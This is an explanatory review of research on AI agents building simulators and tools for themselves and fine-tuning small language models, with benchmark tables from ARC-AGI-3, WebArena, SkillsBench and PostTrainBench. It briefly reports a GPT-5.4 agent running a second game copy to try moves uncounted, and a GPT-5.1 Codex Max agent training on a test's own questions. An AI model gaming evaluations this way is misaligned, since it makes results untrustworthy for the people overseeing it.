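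Even tests of the inference function can miss faults. Aguilar Martín designed a small game called Beacon and a deliberately faulty inference function for it. The function passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. *Mind-Studio* (2026) instead checks simulators of partially hidden games by comparing their predictions with the real game pixel by pixel.

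### Simulators written during play

Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini the rules in advance. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games for testing AI systems, an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal as it plays. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. Trial and error in the game therefore lowers the score, but moves tried in a simulator don't count as actions.

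Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had an agent write a simulator of each game as it played and correct the simulator whenever it failed to reproduce what the agent had seen. The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4. It wrote the simulator and the planner, but people supplied much of the structure around them. A controller restarted failed levels and repeatedly prompted the agent to simplify its code. The agent also had templates to fill in, programs that checked the simulator against past observations, and a program that stopped a plan as soon as the real game differed from the prediction. None of these contained information about a particular game.

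A later experiment tested how much the simulator mattered. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of the agent. One only had to keep written notes about the game. Another also had to maintain a simulator and planning code. A third had regular instructions to simplify its code as well, and the last also had templates and programs for checking the simulator. Each version played the same 25 games once per setting:

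| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Simulator | Simulator, simplified | Simulator, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulator without the checks lowered the score in three of the four settings. The checked version always scored highest, but it used about two to three times the computing resources of the version with notes, and its lead was sometimes small. Using a stronger model or more reasoning often made a larger difference.

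The gap was also small for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Rodionov tested with an updated harness. At the model's highest effort, the agent with notes completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0, while the agent with a checked simulator scored 98.8. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out after the games became public, so their training data may have included the games.

All four versions could run Python at any time, so even the agent with notes could write short programs and throw them away. The experiment therefore measures the value of maintaining a simulator, and its results do not show that writing code is unnecessary. Individual runs also varied a lot. On one game, the checked version scored 85.9 with GPT-5.5 at high effort but 4.8 with the same model at extra-high effort.

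Some agents found an easier way to get a perfect simulator than building one. During early development, a GPT-5.4 agent appears to have started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there, where they did not count. Rodionov discarded such runs and blocked second copies in the later harness.

### Gemini's tools in Pokémon

Gemini's Pokémon games are a longer test of tool building, during which the division of work between people and the model changed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025, it had two helpers, one for finding routes and one for boulder puzzles. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes both as copies of Gemini with special instructions. The developer had added them to the harness, but Gemini had written most of their instructions. Neither helper was a program. The route finder's instructions, quoted from the report in *A Language for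 Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), were to "mentally simulate a path-finding algorithm".

For the next game, Pokémon Yellow Legacy, the developers replaced these helpers with general commands for running code and creating tools. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini then wrote its own route finders and other reusable programs without being asked to. People still edited Gemini's main instructions and the built-in functions between runs.

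Karten and colleagues later automated this work. In their system, Gemini plays while a second copy regularly reviews the recent play, repairs programs that failed and adds new ones. At first, the routes from Gemini's best navigation programs were nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible routes, but the difference soon fell below 10% and stayed there. This comparison does not depend on how well Gemini played the rest of the game.

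The system also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro play more cheaply. In Pokémon Emerald up to the third gym, the model reached every milestone at a typical cost of $130 with the system, compared with 98% of milestones for $215 without it. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash-Lite did worse with the system, reaching at most 13% of the milestones instead of 20%. The system also changed Gemini's instructions and notes, but Karten and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the programs.

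People still gave Gemini a good deal of help. The harness supplied a text map of the area on screen, taken from the game's memory, because models are poor at reading positions from the picture. The map contained no routes or hints, but it showed where the walls were, which a route finder needs to know and Gemini would otherwise have had to work out from the image. The harness also supplied the commands for creating tools and the schedule of reviews.

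A tool can also make things worse. During the Yellow Legacy run, Gemini was trying to fly to a place called the Power Plant and kept scrolling past its choice in a menu. It deleted an existing menu tool, wrote a new one and left itself a note to trust the new tool's output. Then it called the tool in the wrong format, so the harness ignored the tool and pressed the down button. Gemini treated this as the tool's output and repeated the same call 842 times. It was stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours, before it worked out that the game doesn't allow flying to the Power Plant.

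### When writing software is enough

This kind of software can fill a gap if someone can state the rules or work them out, code can represent the situation, and there is enough computing power to search it. Connect Four meets all three conditions. Gin rummy has written rules, but Gemini could not turn them into a working program. Models have difficulty turning a screen full of Pokémon scenery into data, so the harness did that instead. The 4×4 puzzle has simple rules and a board that is easy to store, but the search is practical only with a good algorithm.

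Recognising faces fails the first condition. A photograph is easy to represent because it is a grid of numbers, but nobody can write down a rule for which grids show the same person. A turn of the head or a change in the light alters almost every number, while photographs of two strangers in the same pose may be similar. More search doesn't help, because a search program needs a way to tell whether it has found the right answer, and for faces that is the missing skill. As with promoters, though, people can label examples for a neural network to learn from.

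## Whether a self-written tool helps the model that wrote it

Gemini played Connect Four far better with the simulator it had written than without it. Many self-written tools help the models that wrote them less than this, and some lower the model's score. Early work on tool making mostly aimed instead to save money.

### What GPT-4 gained from its own tools

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATM, the arrangement mentioned earlier for passing tools to a cheaper model. GPT-4 saw three solved examples of a task and wrote a Python function for it. GPT-4 then used three more examples to test the function and to show how to turn a question into a function call. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, used the function on 240 new questions.

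GPT-4 also answered the questions with its own tools, so the results show whether the maker gained. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | What the tool does | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with tool | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | Tries every order | 88.8 | 86.6 | 66.4 | 79.7 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | Simulates the swaps | 100 | 100 | 61.6 | 99.6 |
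| Closing open brackets | Keeps a list of open brackets | 63.6 | 87.5 | 20.4 | 92.2 |
| Sorting words | Sorts them | 90.9 | 99.1 | 59.2 | 98.3 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | Searches or calculates | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Finding a meeting time | Compares free periods | 55.6 | 100 | 18.9 | 100 |

GPT-3.5 improved on all six tasks and GPT-4 on four. The last two rows overstate the tools' benefit, because the models alone had to answer those tasks without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-4's gains of 8 points on sorting and 24 on brackets are more reliable.

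Exact computation isn't always enough. In the ordering task, the tool checks all 120 possible orders, but the model still has to translate each clue into code, and GPT-4 probably made most of its remaining mistakes in that step. The model's input also mattered in the bracket task, where GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 with the same tool because it sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the sequence on.

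Cai and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 GPT-4's written reasoning on example problems instead of a program. Its accuracy on the ordering task was 36.8%, compared with 79.7% with the program and 66.4% with human-written examples of reasoning. On the swapping task, it was 63.2% with GPT-4's reasoning and 99.6% with the program. Most of the benefit therefore came from running code, and seeing a stronger model's reasoning on similar problems helped little.

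### When a tool can add skill

A likely explanation is that a tool that records the model's own procedure saves effort but adds little skill, while one that adds exact computation, new data or search can do things the model can't. For example, the Connect Four planner tried far more moves than Gemini could work through in text.

A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose a task includes a step that the model gets right with probability q on its own. A tool does the step correctly with probability t, and the model chooses the tool and calls it properly with probability c. The tool improves the step only if

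c × t > q

A hypothetical tool with t = 0.98 and c = 0.95 gets a step right about 93% of the time (c × t). A weak model that clicks through a menu correctly 75% of the time gains 18 percentage points on that step by using the tool. A strong model that already does so 97% of the time loses 4 points. If the step is instead multiplying two very long numbers, which the strong model might get right 10% of the time, an equally reliable tool adds 83 points.

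A tool that only repeats what a model already does is unlikely to succeed much more often than the model does on its own. But a model that succeeds on 60% of its attempts can save a successful one as a tool and reuse it, which helps as long as the same steps work next time.

### Tools for using websites

Web agents are a useful test of this explanation because most of their self-written tools record procedures. A typical tool combines a series of clicks and keystrokes into one command, such as one for searching an online shop.

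Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, tested three sets of tools, each in its own harness, with five models. GPT-5-mini had written the tools for a system called WALT, and GPT-4o had written those for SkillWeaver. People had written the tools for Hybrid-Agent, which send requests directly to a website's software instead of clicking through its pages. These are the percentages of tasks that agents completed on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, first without tools and then with them:

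| Model using the tools | Tools by GPT-5-mini | Tools by GPT-4o | Tools by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 | 36.5 → 49.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 | 19.3 → 38.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 | 26.2 → 42.7 |
| Mistral Large | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 | 16.6 → 31.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 | 10.1 → 22.5 |

The tools GPT-5-mini wrote helped the three models that were weaker than it in the same harness. They made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini and made GPT-5 slightly worse. The pattern was similar on VisualWebArena, a related test that emphasizes images more, where GPT-5-nano gained 7.1 points, GPT-5-mini gained 1.6 and GPT-5 lost 0.9. The tools GPT-4o wrote consistently helped only GPT-5-nano, the weakest of the five models.

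Lou and colleagues then varied the model that wrote the tools. They did this on two websites, a shop's administration pages (with SkillWeaver) and a forum (with WALT):

| Tools written by | Shop: GPT-5 | Shop: GPT-5-mini | Shop: GPT-5-nano | Forum: GPT-5 | Forum: GPT-5-mini | Forum: GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 43.4 | 25.3 | 9.9 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 37.7 | 31.6 | 24.6 |
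| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 29.7 | 16.5 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 44.5 | 31.3 | 17.6 | 48.2 | 43.0 | 29.8 |

GPT-5 completed about two more tasks on the shopping website and one more on the forum when it used tools it had written itself. GPT-5-mini's score rose 4.4 points on the shopping website and fell 5.3 on the forum when it used its own tools, but rose on both when it used GPT-5's. Lou and colleagues conclude that tool writing mainly transfers skill from stronger models to weaker ones. They chose these two websites because tools had made the clearest difference there, so the effects elsewhere may be smaller.

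The human-written tools helped every model, including GPT-5. This fits the explanation, since direct requests give an agent a way into the website that clicking does not. But these tools covered an average of 437 functions per website, compared with 8 for WALT. GPT-5 also scored higher in WALT's harness without tools (52.9) than in Hybrid-Agent's with them (49.9), on largely the same tasks, so some of the gain from the human-written tools may only have made up for a weaker harness.

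Even when tools worked, agents in all three systems also used more tokens with them. Only WALT's tools reduced the number of steps per task. Many of SkillWeaver's tools were so specific that agents never called them.

### What a comparison with and without tools measures

An agent given a tool can call it, but it also has to read the tool's description and may use more computation. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of experiments that run the same tasks with and without a tool, Zhang (2026) argues that this comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. The combined effect is the right measure for deciding whether to switch the tool on, but it does not show which change made the difference, or whether the agent could have used the same resources better in another way. Zhang cites an experiment by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from adding modules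 to web agents often disappeared once the agent without them could take 15 steps instead of 10, although that agent also received shortened versions of the pages.

Comparing tasks where an agent used tools with tasks where it didn't is much less informative. In Lou and colleagues' experiments with WALT, agents completed 56.3% of the tasks where they called no tools and 32.1% of those where they called two or more. The tools may have caused some of these failures, but agents may also call more tools when a task is hard.

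Repeating the same tasks without tools doesn't fully solve this problem if the researcher looks only at tasks where the agent chose to use a tool. Zhang gives the example of an agent that succeeds half the time and happens to call a useless tool only in runs that succeed. The runs with a tool call have a 100% success rate, while separate runs of the same tasks without the tool still succeed half the time, so the tool appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points.

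Chance can also make a tool that has no effect look harmful. If an agent succeeds half the time with or without a tool, and runs each task once each way, it will succeed without the tool and fail with it on about a quarter of the tasks. With three runs each way, it will succeed less often with the tool on about 34% of tasks. GPT-5's one or two extra successes with its own website tools are therefore very weak evidence that the tools helped.

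### Guides that agents write for themselves

An agent can also record a procedure in words. Many coding agents can load guides called Agent Skills, which are folders of written instructions that may also contain scripts and reference files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without expert-selected guides. The guides covered general methods, and the researchers rejected any that contained a task's solution. The guides raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

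In three of the combinations, the agents also tried writing their own guides before starting the task:

| Model and harness | No guide | Own guide | Expert guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The expert guides could contain knowledge that the models lacked, such as where to find reliable data, oddities in a file format, or settings that experts had already tuned. Across all 18 combinations, the gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and much smaller in software (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where models already have extensive knowledge. Some guides also described the output format that the automatic checker required, so not all of the gain came from subject expertise.

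This explanation accounts for a model's own guide adding little, but not for it lowering the success rate by 8 to 12 points. After examining the runs, Li and colleagues attribute the loss to agents that never found their guides, effort spent on writing instead of the task, and guides that presented errors as fact. The experiment therefore measures the whole process of writing and using a guide, so the text itself may be less harmful than the scores suggest.

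Lou and colleagues rewrote GPT-4o's website tools as plain text, and GPT-5 did better with the text than with the original tools or nothing. It is harder to explain why a weaker model's record of its own procedure helped a stronger model. GPT-4o had made the tools by exploring the websites, so the text may have contained facts about the sites that GPT-5 did not know. GPT-5 could also ignore any advice that didn't fit the page in front of it, which it could not do while running a program.

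### Tools that contain mistakes

A program that could add exact computation is no help if the model writes it badly. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, studied where the writing goes wrong. Models received a description of what users needed, but no technical specification. They had to design a set of tools, including each tool's name and inputs, and then write the code. The benchmark covers 86 such sets, with 508 tools and 9,441 tests. Models either wrote everything in one attempt or could run and repair their code over up to ten steps. All scores run from 0 to 1:

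| Measure | GPT-5.1, one attempt | GPT-5.1, with repair | Gemini 3 Flash, one attempt | Gemini 3 Flash, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software starts and responds | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Interface matches the reference | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Tools pass the easier tests | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Tools pass the strict tests | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Usefulness in real tasks | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

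Repair fixed most problems with startup and interface design, but logic errors more often remained. Even after repair, only about a quarter of the tools passed the strict tests, which include unusual and invalid inputs. The tools were more useful than this pass rate suggests, perhaps because ordinary tasks rarely involve such inputs.

A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, used the finished tools in every case, so these scores do not show whether GPT-5.1 or Gemini would gain from their own tools. Xia and colleagues also report different figures in their discussion and main results for some of the same tests, so the exact values are uncertain.

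### Training a model to write tools for itself

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (August 2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 13 kinds of puzzle to make it better at both writing and using tools. In half of the training tasks, the model wrote a tool from four easy examples, and its reward depended partly on how well the tool worked on 16 harder questions. In the other half, it used a tool after seeing only a description of the tool's inputs and purpose. Because the same model did both tasks, training encouraged it to write descriptions that it could follow.

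The researchers then tested the model on ten kinds of puzzle that it had not trained on:

| Method | Accuracy on all ten | Algebra | Algorithms | Average length of output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, reasoning in text | 55.7% | 56.8% | 48.6% | 3,206 |
| Untrained model, writing its own tools | 58.3% | 38.6% | 90.2% | 174 |
| Trained model, writing its own tools | 79.9% | 97.9% | 93.0% | 100 |

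Before training, the model's tools nearly doubled its accuracy on algorithm puzzles but made it worse at algebra. The explanation accounts for the puzzle result, since these tools add exact computation. The algebra result shows that a model can lose accuracy by relying on its own unreliable code. Extra computation while answering can't explain the gains, because the model wrote far less text with tools than without.

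The 55.7% is the model's score before training, so the 24-point gain combines the effect of the tools with any general improvement from training. Learning to write and use tools together seems to have helped. In a separate comparison, a tool writer and a tool user trained separately reached 58.9% on the new puzzles, while the jointly trained model reached 78.3%. But the two versions also differed in which model tried out the tools during training, so joint training may not account for the whole difference.

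The trained 4B model's tools also worked for a much larger model, which doesn't fit the pattern of strong models helping weaker ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 70.2% on 25 tasks with tools it had written itself and 76.6% with the 4B model's tools. The difference was largest on questions about long tables, where accuracy rose from 0.7% to 38.8%. A smaller model trained to write tools can evidently write better ones than a larger model without that training. But the experiment did not test the 30B model without tools, so it does not show how much either set helped.

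## Fine-tuning a narrow model

Nobody can write down rules for some skills, such as recognising faces. To make a tool for such a skill, a builder usually takes a *base model*, which other people have trained on a lot of general data, and trains it further for that one task.

Developers of language models call this further training *post-training*. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three main methods: imitating example answers, learning from people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Agents have mostly used the first, sometimes followed by the third.

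### The work around the training

To build a small language model that answers multiple-choice science questions, an AI system first picks a base model that fits in the available memory and can already answer some science questions. It then gathers questions with correct answers and removes any that also appear in the test.

The model next has to learn the answer format, because a base model has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may write three more questions or discuss the options without choosing one, and the scoring program marks both as wrong. On the graduate-level science questions in PostTrainBench, the test of model training introduced earlier, the four base models averaged 8.5% before fine-tuning, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no chat formatting, the same models averaged 22.6%. Their knowledge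 of science had not changed, so most of the shortfall from 25% came from the form of their answers.

A model also has to learn to stop when its answer is complete. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repeatedly trained small models without changing the setting for the marker that ends an answer, so the models kept writing after they had finished answering.

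After training, the builder scores the model on questions that were not in the training data, then reads the wrong answers to decide what to change. If the model fails at chemistry, it may need more chemistry examples. If it picks the right option but writes it in the wrong place, the examples need a different layout.

### Imitating example answers

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training changes the weights so that the tokens in the example answers become more probable. The quantity that training reduces, the *loss*, is

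loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gives a correct token a probability of 20%, that token contributes −ln 0.20 = 1.61. At 60% it contributes 0.51, and at 100% nothing. Software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The size of these steps is the *learning rate*. If it is too high, training can destroy what the base model already knew.

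This method needs complete answers to copy, and the model will copy their mistakes too.

### Training a small part of the model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every number. LoRA, the adapter method mentioned earlier, leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, but the builder only has to train r × (d + k) numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r = 16, the counts are

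- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- LoRA: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many.

B normally starts as all zeros, so the model begins training exactly as it was.

The correction is less flexible than a full update. A reduces the matrix's 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B maps those to the output, so the correction can respond to only 16 features of the input. That is often enough to teach a format or a narrow skill, but less likely to be enough for a large body of new knowledge.

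The main practical benefit of LoRA is that it uses less memory. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software stores several values for each one. A model with 4 billion weights then needs about 64 gigabytes, most of the 80 gigabytes on an H100, before counting the training examples. With LoRA, the fixed weights take 2 bytes each, or 8 gigabytes in total, and the adapter adds little.

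### Learning from scored attempts

The version of reinforcement learning that agents have used most is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

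Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Each correct attempt therefore affects the model more than each wrong one.

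If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This is a serious problem for a weak model. The untrained models in PostTrainBench solved 1.7% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. At that rate, if every problem were equally hard, about 13% of groups of eight attempts would contain a correct one, compared with 83% for a model that is right 20% of the time. Builders therefore often use supervised fine-tuning until some attempts succeed, then switch to reinforcement learning.

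### What agents achieved in PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues tested whether agents could do all of this without help. Each of the 28 tasks paired a small model (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with a test. For each task, the agent had ten hours and internet access but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. It could not train on the test's questions or alter the scoring program, and it had to submit a trained version of the model it was given.

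However, the agent could score its model on the target test as often as it liked. This makes the job easier than it would be in practice, where the builder may have to make its own test. It can also inflate the result a little, because the agent can submit whichever version happened to do best on those questions.

These are the March 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent at the time, averaged over the four small models. All figures are percentages:

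| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
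| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The average gives more weight to tests on which the official versions improved least over the base models. AIME counts for 22.7% of it and function calling for 7.5%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the final score as a measure of broad skill at post-training, not of success on any single task. The March results don't support this very well. Opus 4.6 beat the untrained models prompted with examples by 5.1 points, but function calling alone contributed 0.0746 × (75.9 − 1.7) = 5.5 points. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of training produced slightly lower scores than putting examples in the prompt.

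Function calling is probably easy to train because it requires little new knowledge. The model has to turn a request into a correctly written command with the right values, and thousands of examples are available online. The results also varied a lot between repeated runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5 on this test, with a standard deviation of 40.8.

### Beating the official version

In three cases, an agent's model scored higher than the original developer's official version. On function calling, an agent's Gemma-3-4B scored 89% against the official version's 67%, and an agent's SmolLM3-3B scored 91% against 84%. On the science questions, an agent's Gemma-3-4B scored 33% against 31%.

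The science result is weak evidence. The test has 448 questions, so a score of 33% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, as large as the difference. The function-calling results are too large to be explained by chance, but the 89% may be inflated by training on the test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that produced it, trained three of the four base models on the test's own questions, apparently because a file was labelled as training data. Disqualified runs receive the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably came from a run that passed the check for violations, but that check relies on another language model and can miss them.

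If the results are sound, they show the advantage of training for one narrow task. Google had to make Gemma useful for conversation, reasoning, many languages and much else, while the agent could spend all ten hours on function calling and ignore any damage to the model's other abilities.

### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent began with a seven-item plan, checked the clock and the processor, and tested the untrained model, which solved none of 20 problems.

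The agent searched the web for a suitable collection of programming examples and wrote a training script that used LoRA. The script filtered out any example containing one of more than 70 function names from the test. The agent then started training, planning two passes through 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the job was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. The job hit a time limit and stopped.

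This was a planning mistake, because a few minutes of training would have been enough to estimate that the job needed almost 15 hours. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and made one pass through them in larger batches. This job finished, but the trained model would not load because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out from the error message that Gemma also handles images and needed a file for that purpose, and downloaded it. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A further job, with 30,000 examples and two passes, raised the score to 37.3%.

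The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model use. Renting the processor would have added roughly $23 to $28 at the prices Rank and colleagues give. Unlike many of the gains in PostTrainBench, this one could not have come from a better prompt, since the untrained Gemma solved only 0.5% of the problems even with worked examples.

### More time, more thinking and the choice of method

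The agents raised the average score from 7.5 to about 10 to 12 within one hour. GPT-5.1 Codex Max continued to improve up to the ten-hour limit, while Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before ten hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. Within each harness, longer runs tended to score higher, perhaps because the agent used the time well, or because an agent whose work is going well has more reason to continue.

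Higher reasoning effort had mixed effects. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score fell from 19.7 at medium effort to 17.2 at high effort, while GPT-5.3 Codex's rose from 13.8 to 17.8. Rank and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 Codex Max lost track of its work at high effort. It used nearly twice as many tokens, so the harness had to compress the record of earlier steps more often.

Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, although Opus 4.6 scored higher overall (23.2 against 16.4). Many agents wrote several versions of their training script, but they mostly changed data, layout and settings. Agents also tended to stick with a preferred method. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in almost every task, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro chose full fine-tuning in about two-thirds.

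Other researchers have found the same narrowness. *Athanor* (2026) cites an analysis of PostTrainBench runs in which agents rarely changed strategy between training attempts. Keeping to a familiar method is sensible when time is short, but it may explain why performance on competition mathematics hardly improved, since copying example answers is a slow way to teach a small model to reason.

### Newer agents and a changed test

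Scores rose quickly with each generation of models. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduces a training system of the same name, reports results for the seven tests. The reference scores are unchanged, at 7.5 for the untrained models and 51.1 for the official ones. Opus 4.7 scored 28.6, Opus 4.8 scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2. The scoring rules have changed slightly since March, and a model that ends up worse than it started now counts as unchanged, which mainly helps weak agents.

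PostTrainBench 1.2 then dropped function calling. *RSI-Prime* (2026) lists the weights of the remaining six tests, which are the old weights scaled up to fill the space. A score from version 1.2 is therefore not comparable with any of the figures above. The effect of the change becomes visible if the new weights are applied to the older results, as in the last column here:

| Builder | Seven tests | Function calling only | Six tests, new weights |
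|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 92.0 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 47.1 | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | 9.7 | 34 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 | 47.9 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | 76.9 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | 56.1 | 25 |
| Official versions of the small models | 51.1 | 85.0 | 48 |

The last column is calculated from the old runs and does not replace new runs under version 1.2, but it shows how much the ranking depended on one test. In that column, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer leads Opus 4.8, and Kimi K3 is ahead of both. Kimi K3's 9.7% on function calling may not reflect poor training, because disqualified runs are given the untrained model's score.

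The progress since March is real in either case. With the new weights, Opus 4.6's March results come to about 19, the same as the untrained models with examples. The later agents score well above that, so their training now improves results more than a better prompt does. They still score far below the official versions, especially in competition mathematics, where their best score is 11.7% and the official average is 29.2%.

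### Giving the agent a better procedure

Part of the remaining gap comes from how agents organise the work, and several groups have tried to improve that without changing the builder. AutoTrainess gives the agent fixed procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records, and rules drawn from people's experience. With it, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6. The models GPT-5.4 trained with these procedures reached 96.8% on function calling but only 1.7% on competition mathematics, so the procedures seem to help most where careful execution is enough.

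TrainExplorer is meant to widen the range of training methods that agents try. Its developers collected more than 300 papers on training, and a planning agent chose promising methods from them before the work began. A second agent proposes a change, a third writes and runs the code, and a fourth compares the results with the earlier version's. Each round changes only one component, such as the data or the training method. If an agent added worked reasoning to its data and changed how it packs examples together in the same round, it could not tell from a higher score which change had helped.

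With GLM-5.2, this raised the score from 31.7 to 39.0. The agents changed strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for GLM-5.2 in Claude Code. A test on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, separated the two ideas:

| Version of TrainExplorer | Score |
|---|---|
| One change at a time, no planning from papers | 32.5 |
| Planning from papers, several changes at once | 34.2 |
| Both | 37.8 |

Both ideas seem to matter, although the results cover only one base model. People also built the library of papers around seven subjects that closely match the seven tests. On an unfamiliar task, the system would have to find the relevant papers itself, so the 39.0 probably overstates how well it would do.

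### Training the builder to train models

Gao and colleagues changed the builder instead. They reasoned that a model could learn to do post-training from examples of successful post-training, just as it learns other skills. This required many training tasks, so they had agents build them from published research. The agents found 547 candidate datasets and tests, got 315 of them running, and kept 281 after removing those that gave unreliable scores or didn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

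Frontier models then worked on these tasks, with extra instructions that warned them about common mistakes. Gao and colleagues discarded sessions that cheated, repeated the known mistakes or failed to improve the small model. They kept 324 sessions, which they cut into 1,240 training examples, and fine-tuned two open models on them. These are the results on PostTrainBench, all from Gao and colleagues' own runs:

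| Builder | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.1 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | – |

The larger Qwen model went from barely useful to slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 after training on a few hundred good sessions. This suggests that much of the skill is practical knowledge a model can learn, such as checking the end marker, looking at failed answers before changing the training recipe, and saving the final model correctly.

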